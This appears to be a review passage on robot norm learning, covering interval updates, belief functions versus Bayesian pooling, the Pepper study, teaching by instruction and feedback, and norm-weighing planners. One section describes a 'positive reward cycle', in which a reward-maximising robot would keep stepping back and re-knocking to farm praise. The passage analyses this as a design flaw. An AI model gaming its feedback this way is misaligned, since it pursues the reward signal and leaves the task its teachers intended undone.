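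The weights in these runs were probably small. In a companion test on a library and a jogging path, Sarathy and colleagues used 30 people's answers per scene. Giving each of 30 answers a weight of 1/30 would leave an interval 0.36 wide, close to the 0.36 to 0.38 that Agent 1 reached. In that test, repeated runs through the answers in random order ended close to the single run in a fixed order, as one would expect with small weights.

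### Pepper asks for permission

Neither of these tests involved a physical robot, but *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) used Pepper, a humanoid robot that can talk. The experimenters drove it by hand to ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place Pepper looked around, guessed what kind of room it was in and asked the experimenter to confirm. It recognised four of the five rooms of a kind it had seen before, and identified four of the five new kinds as new.

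Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether it was permitted to do an action chosen at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Three questions took about ten seconds. The experimenter typed answers based on earlier norm studies, so the test shows that a robot can collect and store norms on the spot, but not that it can learn what the people who use those rooms think.

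It also shows little about how to combine answers. Pepper learned 24 permissions, 18 of them fully certain ([0, 0] or [1, 1]). Ten places with three questions each allow at most 30 answers. The six mixed permissions needed at least two answers each, which leaves at most 18 answers for the 18 certain ones, so each of those rests on a single answer. Whenever Pepper asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, the new answer contradicted the old one.

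The cause is that Ayub and Wagner cite the 2017 model but set a new norm to [0, 0] or [1, 1] after a single answer, whereas the 2017 algorithm would move only part of the way from [0, 1]. In the first library the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted, and in the second that it was, so Pepper's interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The 2017 update could not produce this change, because it multiplies the width by p1, and a width of zero stays at zero. A robot that started from [0, 1] with shrinking weights would hold this permission at [0.33, 0.67], and each of the 18 permissions based on one answer at either [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1]. From those intervals, the robot could tell that it should keep asking.

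### Learning from what people say

The 2017 algorithm gives each person a weight and takes their answer at face value. But people's statements can be ambiguous, and some speakers are more believable than others. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that reads sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and stores the norms they express. It classifies each action as obligatory, optional or forbidden. It separately records how common the behavior is, so it can learn both that people sometimes steal and that they should not. The system extracted a norm from all 100 test sentences that contained one, but also from 4 of the 135 that did not. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The researchers wrote or simplified the sentences themselves, so ordinary speech would be harder.

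Each sentence puts a mass of 0.9 on one status and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The system merges them with Dempster's rule of combination:

m(c) = Σ m1(a) × m2(b) / (1 − K), summed over all a and b whose overlap is c

The system multiplies each mass from one speaker by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two claims have in common. K is the sum of the products from pairs of claims that contradict each other. The system discards these products and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

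In 2024 the same two researchers gave this method a firmer theoretical basis. They argue that ordinary probability theory requires numbers the robot doesn't have. A Bayesian learner, which revises probabilities as new evidence arrives, needs a prior, the probability that the norm holds before anyone has spoken. It also needs the probability of each statement given each possible norm. Nobody can observe people's beliefs directly and count how often they hold them, as one can count the throws of a die.

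The robot may, however, be able to judge how likely the speaker is to be sincere in this situation. The researchers suggest that a listener estimates this by asking how often it would speak its own mind in the speaker's position. Belief functions can carry that probability over to the question about the norm. *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) explains that the Bayesian theory attaches known chances directly to the answers to a question, while belief functions may attach them only to the answers to a related question.

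Suppose a nurse tells the robot in private, "You don't have to knock here." That could mean that knocking is optional or that it is forbidden. The robot puts 0.9 on the pair and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. A second nurse says "Always knock!" while the head nurse is listening, so the robot puts only 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. The products are:

- 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, a contradiction, which the rule discards;
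- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for "not obligatory";
- 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for "obligatory";
- 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 uncommitted.

Dividing the last three values by 0.73 gives 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10. The robot assigns "not obligatory" the interval [0.86, 0.96] without guessing which of its two meanings the first nurse intended.

The researchers derive their method from six axioms, or conditions that they think any way of learning norms from testimony should meet:

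1. Combining statements looks for what they have in common, so speakers who agree strengthen each other's claims.
2. The order of the statements makes no difference.
3. Neither does the way the robot groups them.
4. Counting the same statement again adds nothing.
5. No speaker completely overrides another.
6. The robot never accepts two incompatible norms, such as "obligatory" and "forbidden", at the same time.

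The 2017 update with fixed weights breaks the second axiom, as the worked example shows. Dempster's rule meets the first three but not the fourth. It can also break the fifth, because a speaker whom the robot trusts completely overrides everyone who disagrees. The researchers therefore make the robot keep some doubt about every statement, 0.1 by default, and track which statements it has already counted. They meet the sixth axiom by accepting a norm only if the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The theory describes what a group believes, whether or not the belief is right, and the researchers would add separate moral limits before letting it guide a robot's actions.

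The axioms are sensible, but they don't provide a way to represent a divided group, which a ward needs. Suppose six nurses say the robot must knock and five say it must not, each with a mass of 0.9. Dempster's rule gives "obligatory" a belief of about 0.91, which is enough for the robot to accept it, so one extra nurse turns an almost even split into an accepted norm. The averaging update with shrinking weights instead gives the interval [0.5, 0.58].

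Dempster's rule treats the nurses as independent witnesses to a single fact, such as whether the chief physician has banned visitors. For a fact like that, a sixth witness should count for a lot. Averaging is better for learning a ward's norms, because they consist of what its members demand of each other, so their disagreement is part of what the robot has to learn. The independence that Dempster's rule assumes also fails when the nurses all repeat what they heard from the same supervisor.

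### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of ordinary probability answer that belief functions hide priors rather than avoid them. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) discusses a spy who reports in one of two codes whether the enemy will attack. The receiver knows how likely the spy is to use each code and gets the message "BANANA", which means "no attack" in the code with a 2/3 chance of being used and "I couldn't find out" in the code with a 1/3 chance. Dempster-Shafer theory gives "no attack" a belief of 2/3. A Bayesian gets the same number only by assuming beforehand that the spy was equally likely to find no attack and to find out nothing.

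Laskey then changes the second code so that "BANANA" can mean either "no attack" or "I couldn't find out". The message now fits "no attack" under both codes, so a Bayesian becomes more confident that there will be no attack, whatever the prior, while the belief in Shafer's theory stays at 2/3. The example shows that the theory ignores some information, though Shafer's defenders can reply that the second code still proves nothing about the enemy's plans.

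Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, objects that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, while people usually want the probability that the claim is true. He also shows that if the robot will end up with ordinary probabilities, it can pool the evidence more simply by multiplying likelihoods, which measure how well each possible answer fits each statement.

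One of Olson and Forbus's examples supports this. A robot hears five statements about eating on the bus: two say it is optional, two say it is forbidden and one says it is obligatory. Their system gives "optional" and "forbidden" intervals of about [0.47, 0.48] each and "obligatory" about 0.04. A calculation with likelihoods gives almost the same numbers. If each status gets a likelihood of 1 for every statement that supports it and 0.1 for every statement that doesn't, multiplying these and starting from equal priors gives 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The example also supports Pearl's warning that the width of the interval does not measure conflict, since the intervals are only about 0.01 wide even though the five speakers contradicted each other.

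A robot could estimate its priors from survey data, so the claim that nobody could know them is also too strong. In the survey behind the library test, Sarathy and colleagues found that people accepted about 97% of the permissions that others had named for a place and 66% of those borrowed from other places. Figures like these would be rough priors for an unfamiliar ward, but a few dozen answers would outweigh them.

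The simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) already learn norms by Bayesian inference. They keep a probability for each possible norm and update it as they watch what others do, assuming that the others know and follow the norms. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people thought a norm less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing someone else enforce it. The Bayesian models reproduced both changes because they represent how breaking a norm and enforcing it each depend on whether the norm exists. The 2017 update has no such model, and someone must first translate each observation into a yes or a no.

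The choice of theory may not matter much for a robot that asks simple questions on a ward. A Bayesian method that treated the eleven nurses as independent witnesses would also produce near certainty from a six-to-five split. Belief functions are most useful when people speak ambiguously or the robot knows nothing yet, because an interval of [0, 1] clearly shows that it should ask.

### What the interval leaves out

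The interval measures how sure the robot should be that a norm holds, not how much it matters if the robot breaks it. Suppose everyone on a ward agrees that visitors should say good morning and that nobody may unplug a patient's monitor. After enough answers, both norms could have intervals of [0.95, 1], and asking more people would only narrow them. To tell the two norms apart, the robot also needs to store each norm's strength as a separate number.

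The robot needs both numbers when the evidence is weak. Suppose it has heard one doubtful remark that it must not move a patient's walking frame, and gives this prohibition the interval [0.2, 1]. The centre, 0.6, is too low for a strict threshold like the 0.81 that Wen and colleagues used, so a robot that looked only at the centre would drop the norm and move the frame. But if the prohibition holds, it is probably strong, because a patient who reaches for the missing frame at night could fall. The robot should leave the frame where it is and ask.

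## How do people teach norms to a robot, and can it learn from the mixture?

A nurse can teach the medication robot by instruction or by evaluative feedback. Many learning algorithms accept only one of these, but most people use both.

Chi and Malle (2023), in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, asked people to teach a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and the teachers chose whether to instruct it or evaluate its proposal. 89.5% of the teachers used both methods. The teachers also adapted their method to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle report that the teachers' growing trust in the robot also influenced their choice.

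The 89.5% figure doesn't measure how evenly people mixed the methods, since someone who gave a dozen instructions and one score would still count as using both. People had only these two options, which may have encouraged them to try each one. Nurses on a real ward would also give feedback in other ways, such as explanations, demonstrations and sighs.

Having the robot propose actions is a good idea because the teacher can reject "walk in without knocking" before the robot tries it with a patient. The Norm Learning Game builds on this idea.

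### What errors do to teachers

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), people spent more time teaching robots that made errors and gave them more detailed feedback on particular parts of their movements. The errors could also change which type of feedback people chose. Designers of a learning algorithm therefore can't assume that the mixture of feedback from the first week will stay the same once the robot improves.

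Errors also reduce trust, and a nurse who stops trusting the robot may stop teaching it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual healthcare robot or only to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none. The teachers lost less trust after the early mistakes than the supervisors did, and they took more credit for the improvement, even when the robot learned slowly.

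People who feel responsible for a robot may persevere with it, which could be good for a ward. But the experimenters controlled how the robot behaved, so the credit that teachers took is weak evidence of how well they taught. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. A robot that has learned when to knock may still not have learned when to keep quiet, so a nurse who trained it could easily trust it too much.

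Other studies suggest that teaching a robot does less to protect people's trust in it. In *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, 139 people experienced teaching robots to prepare food. Bigger errors damaged trust more, but even a small one could damage it significantly. In a doctoral thesis on robots taught by children, Tarakli (2026) found that deeper involvement made the children more invested, but that their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behavior. Chi and Malle seem to have moved toward the same view, judging by the title of a 2025 paper of theirs listed by Brown University, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*.

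### Praise as a message

Evaluative feedback resembles the reward in reinforcement learning, with positive numbers for good scores and negative numbers for bad ones. But a robot that learned from a nurse by trying to maximize its total score could behave very badly.

Suppose the nurse gives the robot +1 for knocking, +1 for entering after Ms. Jones answers and +1 for handing over the medication. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so doing the whole job is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The robot could also alternate between knocking and stepping back forever. If the nurse gives no feedback when it steps back, that is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so a reward-maximising robot would stay in the hallway and keep knocking. To prevent this, the nurse would have to score every step back at about −0.54 or lower.

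This trap is called a positive reward cycle. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used it in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* to find out what people mean by praise. Someone who thinks of praise as an incentive should avoid creating such cycles, while someone who uses it to say "yes, that's the right step" has no reason to worry about them.

People on Mechanical Turk trained cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, while staying out of the four garden tiles. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

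Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop that gives the dog a net reward. The researchers also asked how a dog would interpret mixed sequences, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. They counted a loop through the garden as a positive cycle only if the participant's answers implied a net reward for the dog. One loop takes the dog along most of the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Participants' scores for its six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog that wanted treats would do better to repeat the loop than to go home.

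A second experiment tested whether people would correct this once they knew the learner. In it, 37 people trained a single dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop, and people still gave it +0.67 in total. When another 41 people first watched seven days of perfect behavior, the total fell to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Praise for correct steps shrank by about 0.05 a day but never disappeared. In a third set of experiments, people taught algorithms that learned from their feedback, some by maximising it as reward and some by treating it as a signal. The researchers concluded from all three that people are strongly biased towards using praise and punishment to communicate.

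A robot can take praise as communication by asking which behavior the teacher probably wants:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here π* is a policy the teacher might have in mind, h is the history so far, and fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Suppose the robot believes that the nurse is equally likely to want "knock" or "walk straight in", and that she praises a right action nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten. If she praises it for knocking, the probability of "knock" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if she does so again, it rises to about 0.99. After that, the robot has little more to learn from her praise, and it isn't designed to seek praise for its own sake.

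When the researchers grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of scores, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as expected. Another 16 mostly rewarded any step onto the path and punished any step into the garden, even if the dog was walking away from the house. They were scoring whether the move was permissible rather than whether it was the best one. This complicates learning norms because both groups used the same scale, so a robot that received +1 could not tell whether its teacher meant that the move was correct or only that it was permissible.

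### Two older ways to read a score

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that a person scoring an action has already considered its long-term effects. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019) explain in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* that the robot therefore learns to predict the score for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest prediction. Because it doesn't add up future scores as it would with ordinary reward, it has no incentive to step back from the door and knock again for more praise.

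COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, interprets a score as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the robot's average behavior in that state. Suppose knocking is worth 10 and barging in is worth 0. If the robot knocks half the time, its average is 5, so a knock should score +5. Once it knocks nine times in ten, its average is 9, so a knock should score only +1 and barging in should score −9. People often react this way to someone experienced, taking good behavior for granted and getting annoyed by a lapse.

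*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence from MacGlashan and colleagues that people give feedback of this kind. The dog trainers only partly matched this pattern. They praised the dog less as it improved, but a strict COACH teacher would have stopped praising it altogether after a week of perfect behavior.

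### One learner for instructions and scores

TAMER and COACH learn from scores. Hsiung and colleagues wanted a robot that could also use instructions, because Chi and Malle's early studies suggested that most teachers would give it both. Their robot keeps an estimate of how good each kind of place is and revises that estimate after every piece of feedback:

1. The robot describes each state by its features, such as the type of room. Each feature has a weight, and together the weights w give the estimated reward R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) stands for the features of state s.
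2. It treats this estimate as the reward function of a Markov decision process and calculates Q(s, a), the long-term value of each action a in each state s.
3. It turns the values into probabilities with the softmax formula, π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all available actions b. Better actions become more likely, but the others keep some chance.
4. It acts, and the teacher answers with either an instruction or a score.
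5. It changes the weights a little so that its policy fits the answer better, then returns to step 2.

Step 5 uses a different loss, meaning a quantity the robot tries to make small, for each kind of answer. If the teacher names the right action a_f, the loss is

−log π(a_f | s; w)

added up over all the instructions the robot has stored. This loss is small when the policy makes the named actions likely. If the teacher gives a score f for the action a that the robot took, the loss is

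−f × log π(a | s; w)

A positive score f makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. In the formulas, an instruction has the same effect as a score of +1, except that it can apply to an action the robot did not take.

Suppose the robot can go into the hallway, a patient's room or a supply room, and starts with no preference. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it looks only one step ahead and uses a step size of 1.

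| | Hallway | Patient's room | Supply room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the instruction "take the hallway" | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| After a score of −1 for entering the patient's room | 42% | 16% | 42% |

The instruction specifies where the robot should go. The bad score keeps it out of the patient's room but gives it no reason to prefer the hallway to the supply room, even if the supply room is also off limits.

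Praising an action for too long does little harm here, because a positive score changes the weights in proportion to 1 − π(a | s), which shrinks as the action becomes certain. The robot uses scores as evidence about how it should behave and does not plan to earn more praise, which suits people who use praise to communicate.

The learned weights mix the strength of a norm with the amount of evidence for it. A score of −2 moves the weights further than a score of −1, but two scores of −1 move them about as far as one score of −2. A trivial rule that the robot breaks often could therefore end up with the same weight as a serious rule that it broke once. Instructions are even less informative about strength, because the robot could take the same detour around a room whether the penalty for entering was −1 or −10.

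The reward also depends on where the robot is, not on what it does. The robot can learn to stay out of a treatment room, but it could learn "knock before entering" only if its state recorded whether it had knocked.

### The grid test

In this test, all the robot's teachers were programs that knew the best route from every cell, although the abstract describes a robot that "can learn from humans".

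The robot had to cross a 5-by-10 grid of cells in five colors, reach a cell of the goal color and avoid the prohibited colors. After training, the researchers started it from each of the 50 cells and counted how often it reached the goal and how many prohibited cells it entered. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination, over about 100 rounds, and varied how much weight the robot gave to the future.

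There were six kinds of teacher. One only gave instructions. Three scored the robot's latest action without regard to its current policy. Of these, one used raw advantage values, another sorted those values into whole numbers from −2 to +2, and the third ranked how good the action would be if the robot behaved perfectly from then on, with an extra penalty for a violation. The other two scored the long-term prospects of the robot's current policy, one with raw values and the other with ranked values.

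The main comparison was between two of the scoring teachers:

| What the teacher scored | Robot that plans far ahead | Short-sighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term prospects under the robot's current policy, ranked | Reached the goal but committed many violations | Committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal |
| The latest action, assuming perfect behavior afterwards | Reached the goal with few violations | Committed few violations but reached the goal less often |

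Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to a misunderstanding between teacher and robot. The robot treats each score as a rating of its latest action. But a teacher who looks far ahead might give a good score to a shortcut through a prohibited room because the robot is now close to the goal, and the robot would learn that entering the room is acceptable.

This is plausible, but the two teachers differ in three ways. Only one considers the robot's current policy, only one looks far ahead, and only the second adds a penalty for violations. That penalty alone might account for much of the drop in violations.

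The teacher that failed was the one that adjusted its scores to the robot's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people do the same, and if they are right, this result is a problem for learning from human feedback. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the dog trainers seemed to judge single moves against a fixed idea of good behavior, although their praise did fade.

The researchers then mixed instructions with scores from the more successful teacher, choosing between the two at random at each step. With every mixture, the robot committed very few violations and reached the goal fairly often. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. Hsiung and colleagues thought 70% instruction and 30% scoring gave the best compromise.

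The evidence for that ratio is too weak to base a ward's training program on it. The proportions made only a modest difference, and the shaded bands in the published graphs cover a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the curves look better separated than the individual runs were. Real teachers also choose their method for a reason. The researchers expect this to make them better than a random mixture, and it might. But a nurse may also give scores only when she is annoyed, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, warn that each type of feedback can carry its own biases.

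Alternatively, a robot could treat the teacher's choice of method as evidence too. Hsiung and colleagues describe a framework by Jeon and colleagues that does this by assuming teachers are "Boltzmann rational", meaning they choose more helpful feedback more often, but not always. If a nurse switches from instructing to scoring, such a robot might infer something about what she thinks it already knows. Hsiung and colleagues did not adopt this assumption, because teachers differ in personality and style and may not choose so rationally. Their robot therefore learns only from the content of the nurse's feedback.

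### Judging rooms instead of steps

A teacher who has to comment on every move will soon tire. A 5-by-10 grid has 170 possible moves between neighbouring cells, but if the cells were grouped into five rooms, the teacher would need only five judgments to say which rooms the robot may enter.

Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, gave their teachers this option. The same kind of learner received feedback on which rooms were acceptable instead of how to cross each one, and it learned faster and performed better. The experiment again used a grid world and compared teacher models.

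The change would probably suit people too. The experiment asked for ratings of the robot's moves, but the 16 dog trainers who rewarded every step onto the path were rating places. If a robot treated their scores as ratings of its moves, it would learn to wander up and down the path. It would learn what the trainers meant if it treated the scores as ratings of the tiles instead.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction between instructions, which specify what to do ("Turn left here"), and descriptions, which specify what is good or bad ("patients hate it when you come in during a wash"). Instructions work better when the robot has little autonomy, and descriptions when it will have to act on its own. A medication robot spends most of its day without a nurse beside it, so descriptions should be especially useful. The paper's learner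 also takes into account why the speaker chose those words, and in an experiment with people it recovered what they valued.

### Separate buttons for "effective" and "acceptable"

Even a score for a single action can reflect two judgments. If the robot walks straight in and delivers the painkiller quickly, the nurse may be pleased with the delivery but unhappy about its manners. With one scale, she has to combine both judgments into one number.

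Alkoby and colleagues added a second feedback channel to TAMER to make STAR ("Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement"). The person can judge an action as effective or ineffective, and separately as permissible or impermissible. The robot learns two functions from these judgments. H_e(s, a) is a number that predicts how effective an action is, and H_s(s, a) is 1 if the action is permissible and 0 if it is not. The robot checks actions against a "social filter", starting with the most effective, and picks the first one that passes.

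Suppose barging in has an effectiveness of 9, knocking first has 7 and waiting outside has 1, and only barging in is unacceptable. The robot considers barging in, rejects it and knocks. Now suppose the robot had only one number per action, found by adding +1 or −1 for whether the action is effective and +1 or −1 for whether it is acceptable. Barging in and waiting outside would both get 0, so the robot could not tell which was effective and which was acceptable.

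Alkoby and colleagues tested this in a version of Tetris in which two software agents took turns placing colored blocks and shared the goal of clearing rows. Each agent also liked some pairs of neighboring colors and disliked others. For example, placing red next to blue lowered the first agent's satisfaction by 1 point and raised the second agent's by 2.

The team could have one of two social codes. Under the "global" code, a move was unacceptable only if it lowered the team's total satisfaction, so the second agent could place red next to blue. Under the "simple" code, any move that harmed a teammate was unacceptable, so the second agent could not make that placement.

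The researchers compared four designs over the same ten games:

| Design | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness alone | Only whether a move was effective | Most rows cleared, many unacceptable moves |
| Social alone | Only whether a move was permissible | Highest share of permissible moves, fewest rows |
| Blended | Both judgments on one channel | Almost as many rows as effectiveness alone, and a similarly low share of permissible moves |
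| Parallel (the full STAR) | Both judgments on separate channels | Learned both, and came close to the best possible score in the last three games |

"Best possible" here means the most rows the team could clear using only permissible moves. Playing acceptably meant clearing fewer rows. Under the simple code, the effectiveness-alone and blended agents cleared so many more rows than the others that the researchers left them off the graph.

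The blended result is the most useful for a robot designer. Blended feedback gave agents information about the social code throughout, but they mostly failed to learn it because it was mixed with information about winning. If a hospital gave its staff a single thumbs-up button, its robot might likewise learn to be fast without learning the social norms.

This evidence is thin, though, because the feedback again came from a program, using a policy that a person had taught it beforehand. The test therefore does not show whether people can keep the two judgments apart when they are busy. The feedback also concerned a social code that the researchers had defined exactly, whereas a nurse may hesitate over what counts as rude. The dog trainers' feedback suggests that separate buttons would at least help, since some trainers used the scale to rate correctness and others used the same scale to rate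 permissibility.

STAR can't take instructions, and Hsiung's method uses only one kind of score. A designer could combine the two methods by having the robot propose an action and letting the nurse reject it as unacceptable, rate how useful it would be, or name a better one. Scheutz and Little also keep norms apart from reward in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, but their agent learns from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. It must then take the obligatory ones, so it has far fewer possibilities to explore.

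Separating norms from the task makes them easier to learn, but the filter in STAR is crude. It assumes that teammates agree about what is acceptable, though staff on a ward may disagree. It also assumes that every action is either permissible or not, and that at least one permissible action is always available. Alkoby and colleagues accept that this two-way split can't capture all of morality, because killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar. On a ward, the filter would forbid entering without an answer whether Ms. Jones is asleep or has collapsed behind the door.

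## How does a robot weigh norms against its task and against each other?

If Ms. Jones doesn't answer when the robot knocks, it can enter uninvited or deliver her medication late, and either choice breaks a norm. To choose, the robot has to compare the strengths of the two norms, not just recognise them. *NormAct* (2026) found that AI planners given the relevant evidence about a scene made more errors in combining a norm with their goal (26.4%) than in inferring the norm (12.2%).

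### Strength as a common currency

Malle and colleagues expect a robot to weigh norms against its task badly if it converts the norms into units of reward. The robot can measure the time or energy it saves, but the value of keeping a norm is often symbolic and can change with the situation.

They propose turning the task's demands into norms instead. "Be efficient" becomes a mild prescription with a strength of, say, 0.3, and people in the community teach the robot how important speed is compared with politeness. The robot then looks for the plan that reaches its goal with the lowest total penalty for violations. It gets no reward for keeping a norm, because it could then collect endless points for things it isn't doing, such as crashing into each object in the hallway.

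Suppose the robot is at Ms. Jones's door. The strengths here are invented, except that Malle and colleagues also use 0.3 for efficiency.

| Plan | Cost of a routine delivery | Cost of an urgent delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Enter unannounced | 0.7 (announce yourself) | 0.7 (announce yourself) |
| Announce and wait | 0.3 (be efficient) | 0.3 (be efficient) + 0.9 (deliver urgent medication at once) = 1.2 |

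The robot waits when a delivery is routine and goes in when it is urgent. Both choices seem reasonable, but in the urgent case the robot has counted the same delay twice. If the urgency norm had a strength of 0.5, the penalty for waiting would be 0.8 and the robot would still go in, even though each reason for hurrying is weaker than the norm against barging in. Whoever fills the norm base therefore has to check for norms that overlap.

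### When small norms add up

Adding penalties also lets several minor norms outweigh a serious one. Suppose waiting at the door breaks three norms with a penalty of 0.3 each: be efficient, don't loiter in the hallway and serve tea hot. Waiting then has a total penalty of 0.9, while walking in on a patient who may be washing has a penalty of 0.7, so the robot walks in.

The scale from −1 to +1 makes it easy for several mild violations to add up to more than a serious one, because a strong norm can't be many times as strong as a mild one. With the values that the second section derived from Malle's word ratings, three "frowned upon" actions have a total penalty of 1.17, while one "forbidden" action has a penalty of 0.96. Adding the values also relies on the distances between them, which are less certain than their order.

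A designer could widen the gap between weak and strong norms by giving a norm of strength s a weight of 100^s − 1. Strengths of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 would then have weights of about 3, 24 and 62. The serious norm would outweigh the three trivial ones, and it would take nine trivial norms to outweigh it. The urgent delivery would still justify going in. But nobody has measured the right curve, and finding it would require people to judge actual conflicts, because ratings of single words aren't enough.

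### Strict rankings, exceptions and asking for help

With a strict, or "lexicographic", ranking, the robot compares plans on the most important norm and uses the next one only to break ties. No number of trivial norms can then outweigh a serious one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the next.

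Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare ranking with two softer methods. If R is the risk of a bad outcome and C is the cost in time or effort, the robot can

- add a penalty and minimise C + λR;
- set a limit and minimise C while keeping R at or below δ;
- rank the two, minimising R first and C second.

Take a robot that has to get a trolley across the ward, with invented figures:

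| Plan | Minutes | Chance of bumping into someone |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 2 | 3% |
| Back corridor | 6 | 1% |
| Wait until visiting hours end | 60 | 0% |

If a collision counts as 100 lost minutes, the robot takes the hallway, with a total of 5 minutes. If it counts as 500, the robot takes the back corridor, with a total of 11 minutes. The robot also takes the back corridor if its collision risk is limited to 1%. A robot that ranks safety first waits an hour.

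According to Shakerinava and colleagues, a strict ranking is unavoidable when one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies even a small chance of it. No single reward number can represent such priorities, because a finite penalty always makes some small risk acceptable. They concede that such goals may be uncommon in practice. On a ward, almost every movement carries some risk, and two movements rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a robot with a strict ranking would hardly ever consider its second priority.

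Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise another objection, that a fixed ranking gives norms the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations the promise might matter more than someone's welfare. A norm base can partly meet this objection because it stores each norm's strength for each context, so the ranking can change when the robot enters another room.

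People can also settle a conflict in advance by stating an exception, such as "wait for an answer unless the alarm is sounding". This requires no weights, but someone has to foresee the conflict. SocialBot, the program in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), can add exceptions to norms it has already learned, and it responded correctly in all 1,536 test cases.

Malle and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as a norm strength of 0.5, "below which" the robot must consult a supervisor before making a trade-off. Read literally, this rule would make the robot ask about trivial norms and decide about serious ones on its own. It makes more sense for the robot to ask before breaking any norm stronger than 0.5. It would then call a nurse before entering Ms. Jones's room uninvited, if the medication could be delayed that long.

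### Planning around broken norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed the minimal-cost idea into a full planner. It works in four steps:

1. The designer writes each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. "Stay out until the patient answers" becomes ¬inRoom U answered. Each norm also gets a weight w.
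2. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of what matters for that norm, such as whether the patient has answered. The planner adds these records to the state, so the robot remembers the relevant history without storing everything that has happened.
3. At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, it pays w and that norm's automaton stands still for the step.
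4. The robot calculates the policy with the lowest expected total cost. It counts a violation t steps from now at γ^t times its weight, with γ = 0.99.

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, describes the cost more simply as the smallest discounted number of time steps one would have to remove from the robot's history for the norm to hold in the rest.

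The researchers tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking to people who are speaking, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 to not letting a human get injured. The planner therefore treats the robot's job as another norm, as Malle and colleagues proposed.

| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming | Choice |
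|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 | 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the human | At least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 | 200 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, and a human on the phone whom the robot can warn | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96 | 200 | Interrupt the call and leave the glass |

(The human has a 0.125 chance of walking into the glass at each step, and a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives.)

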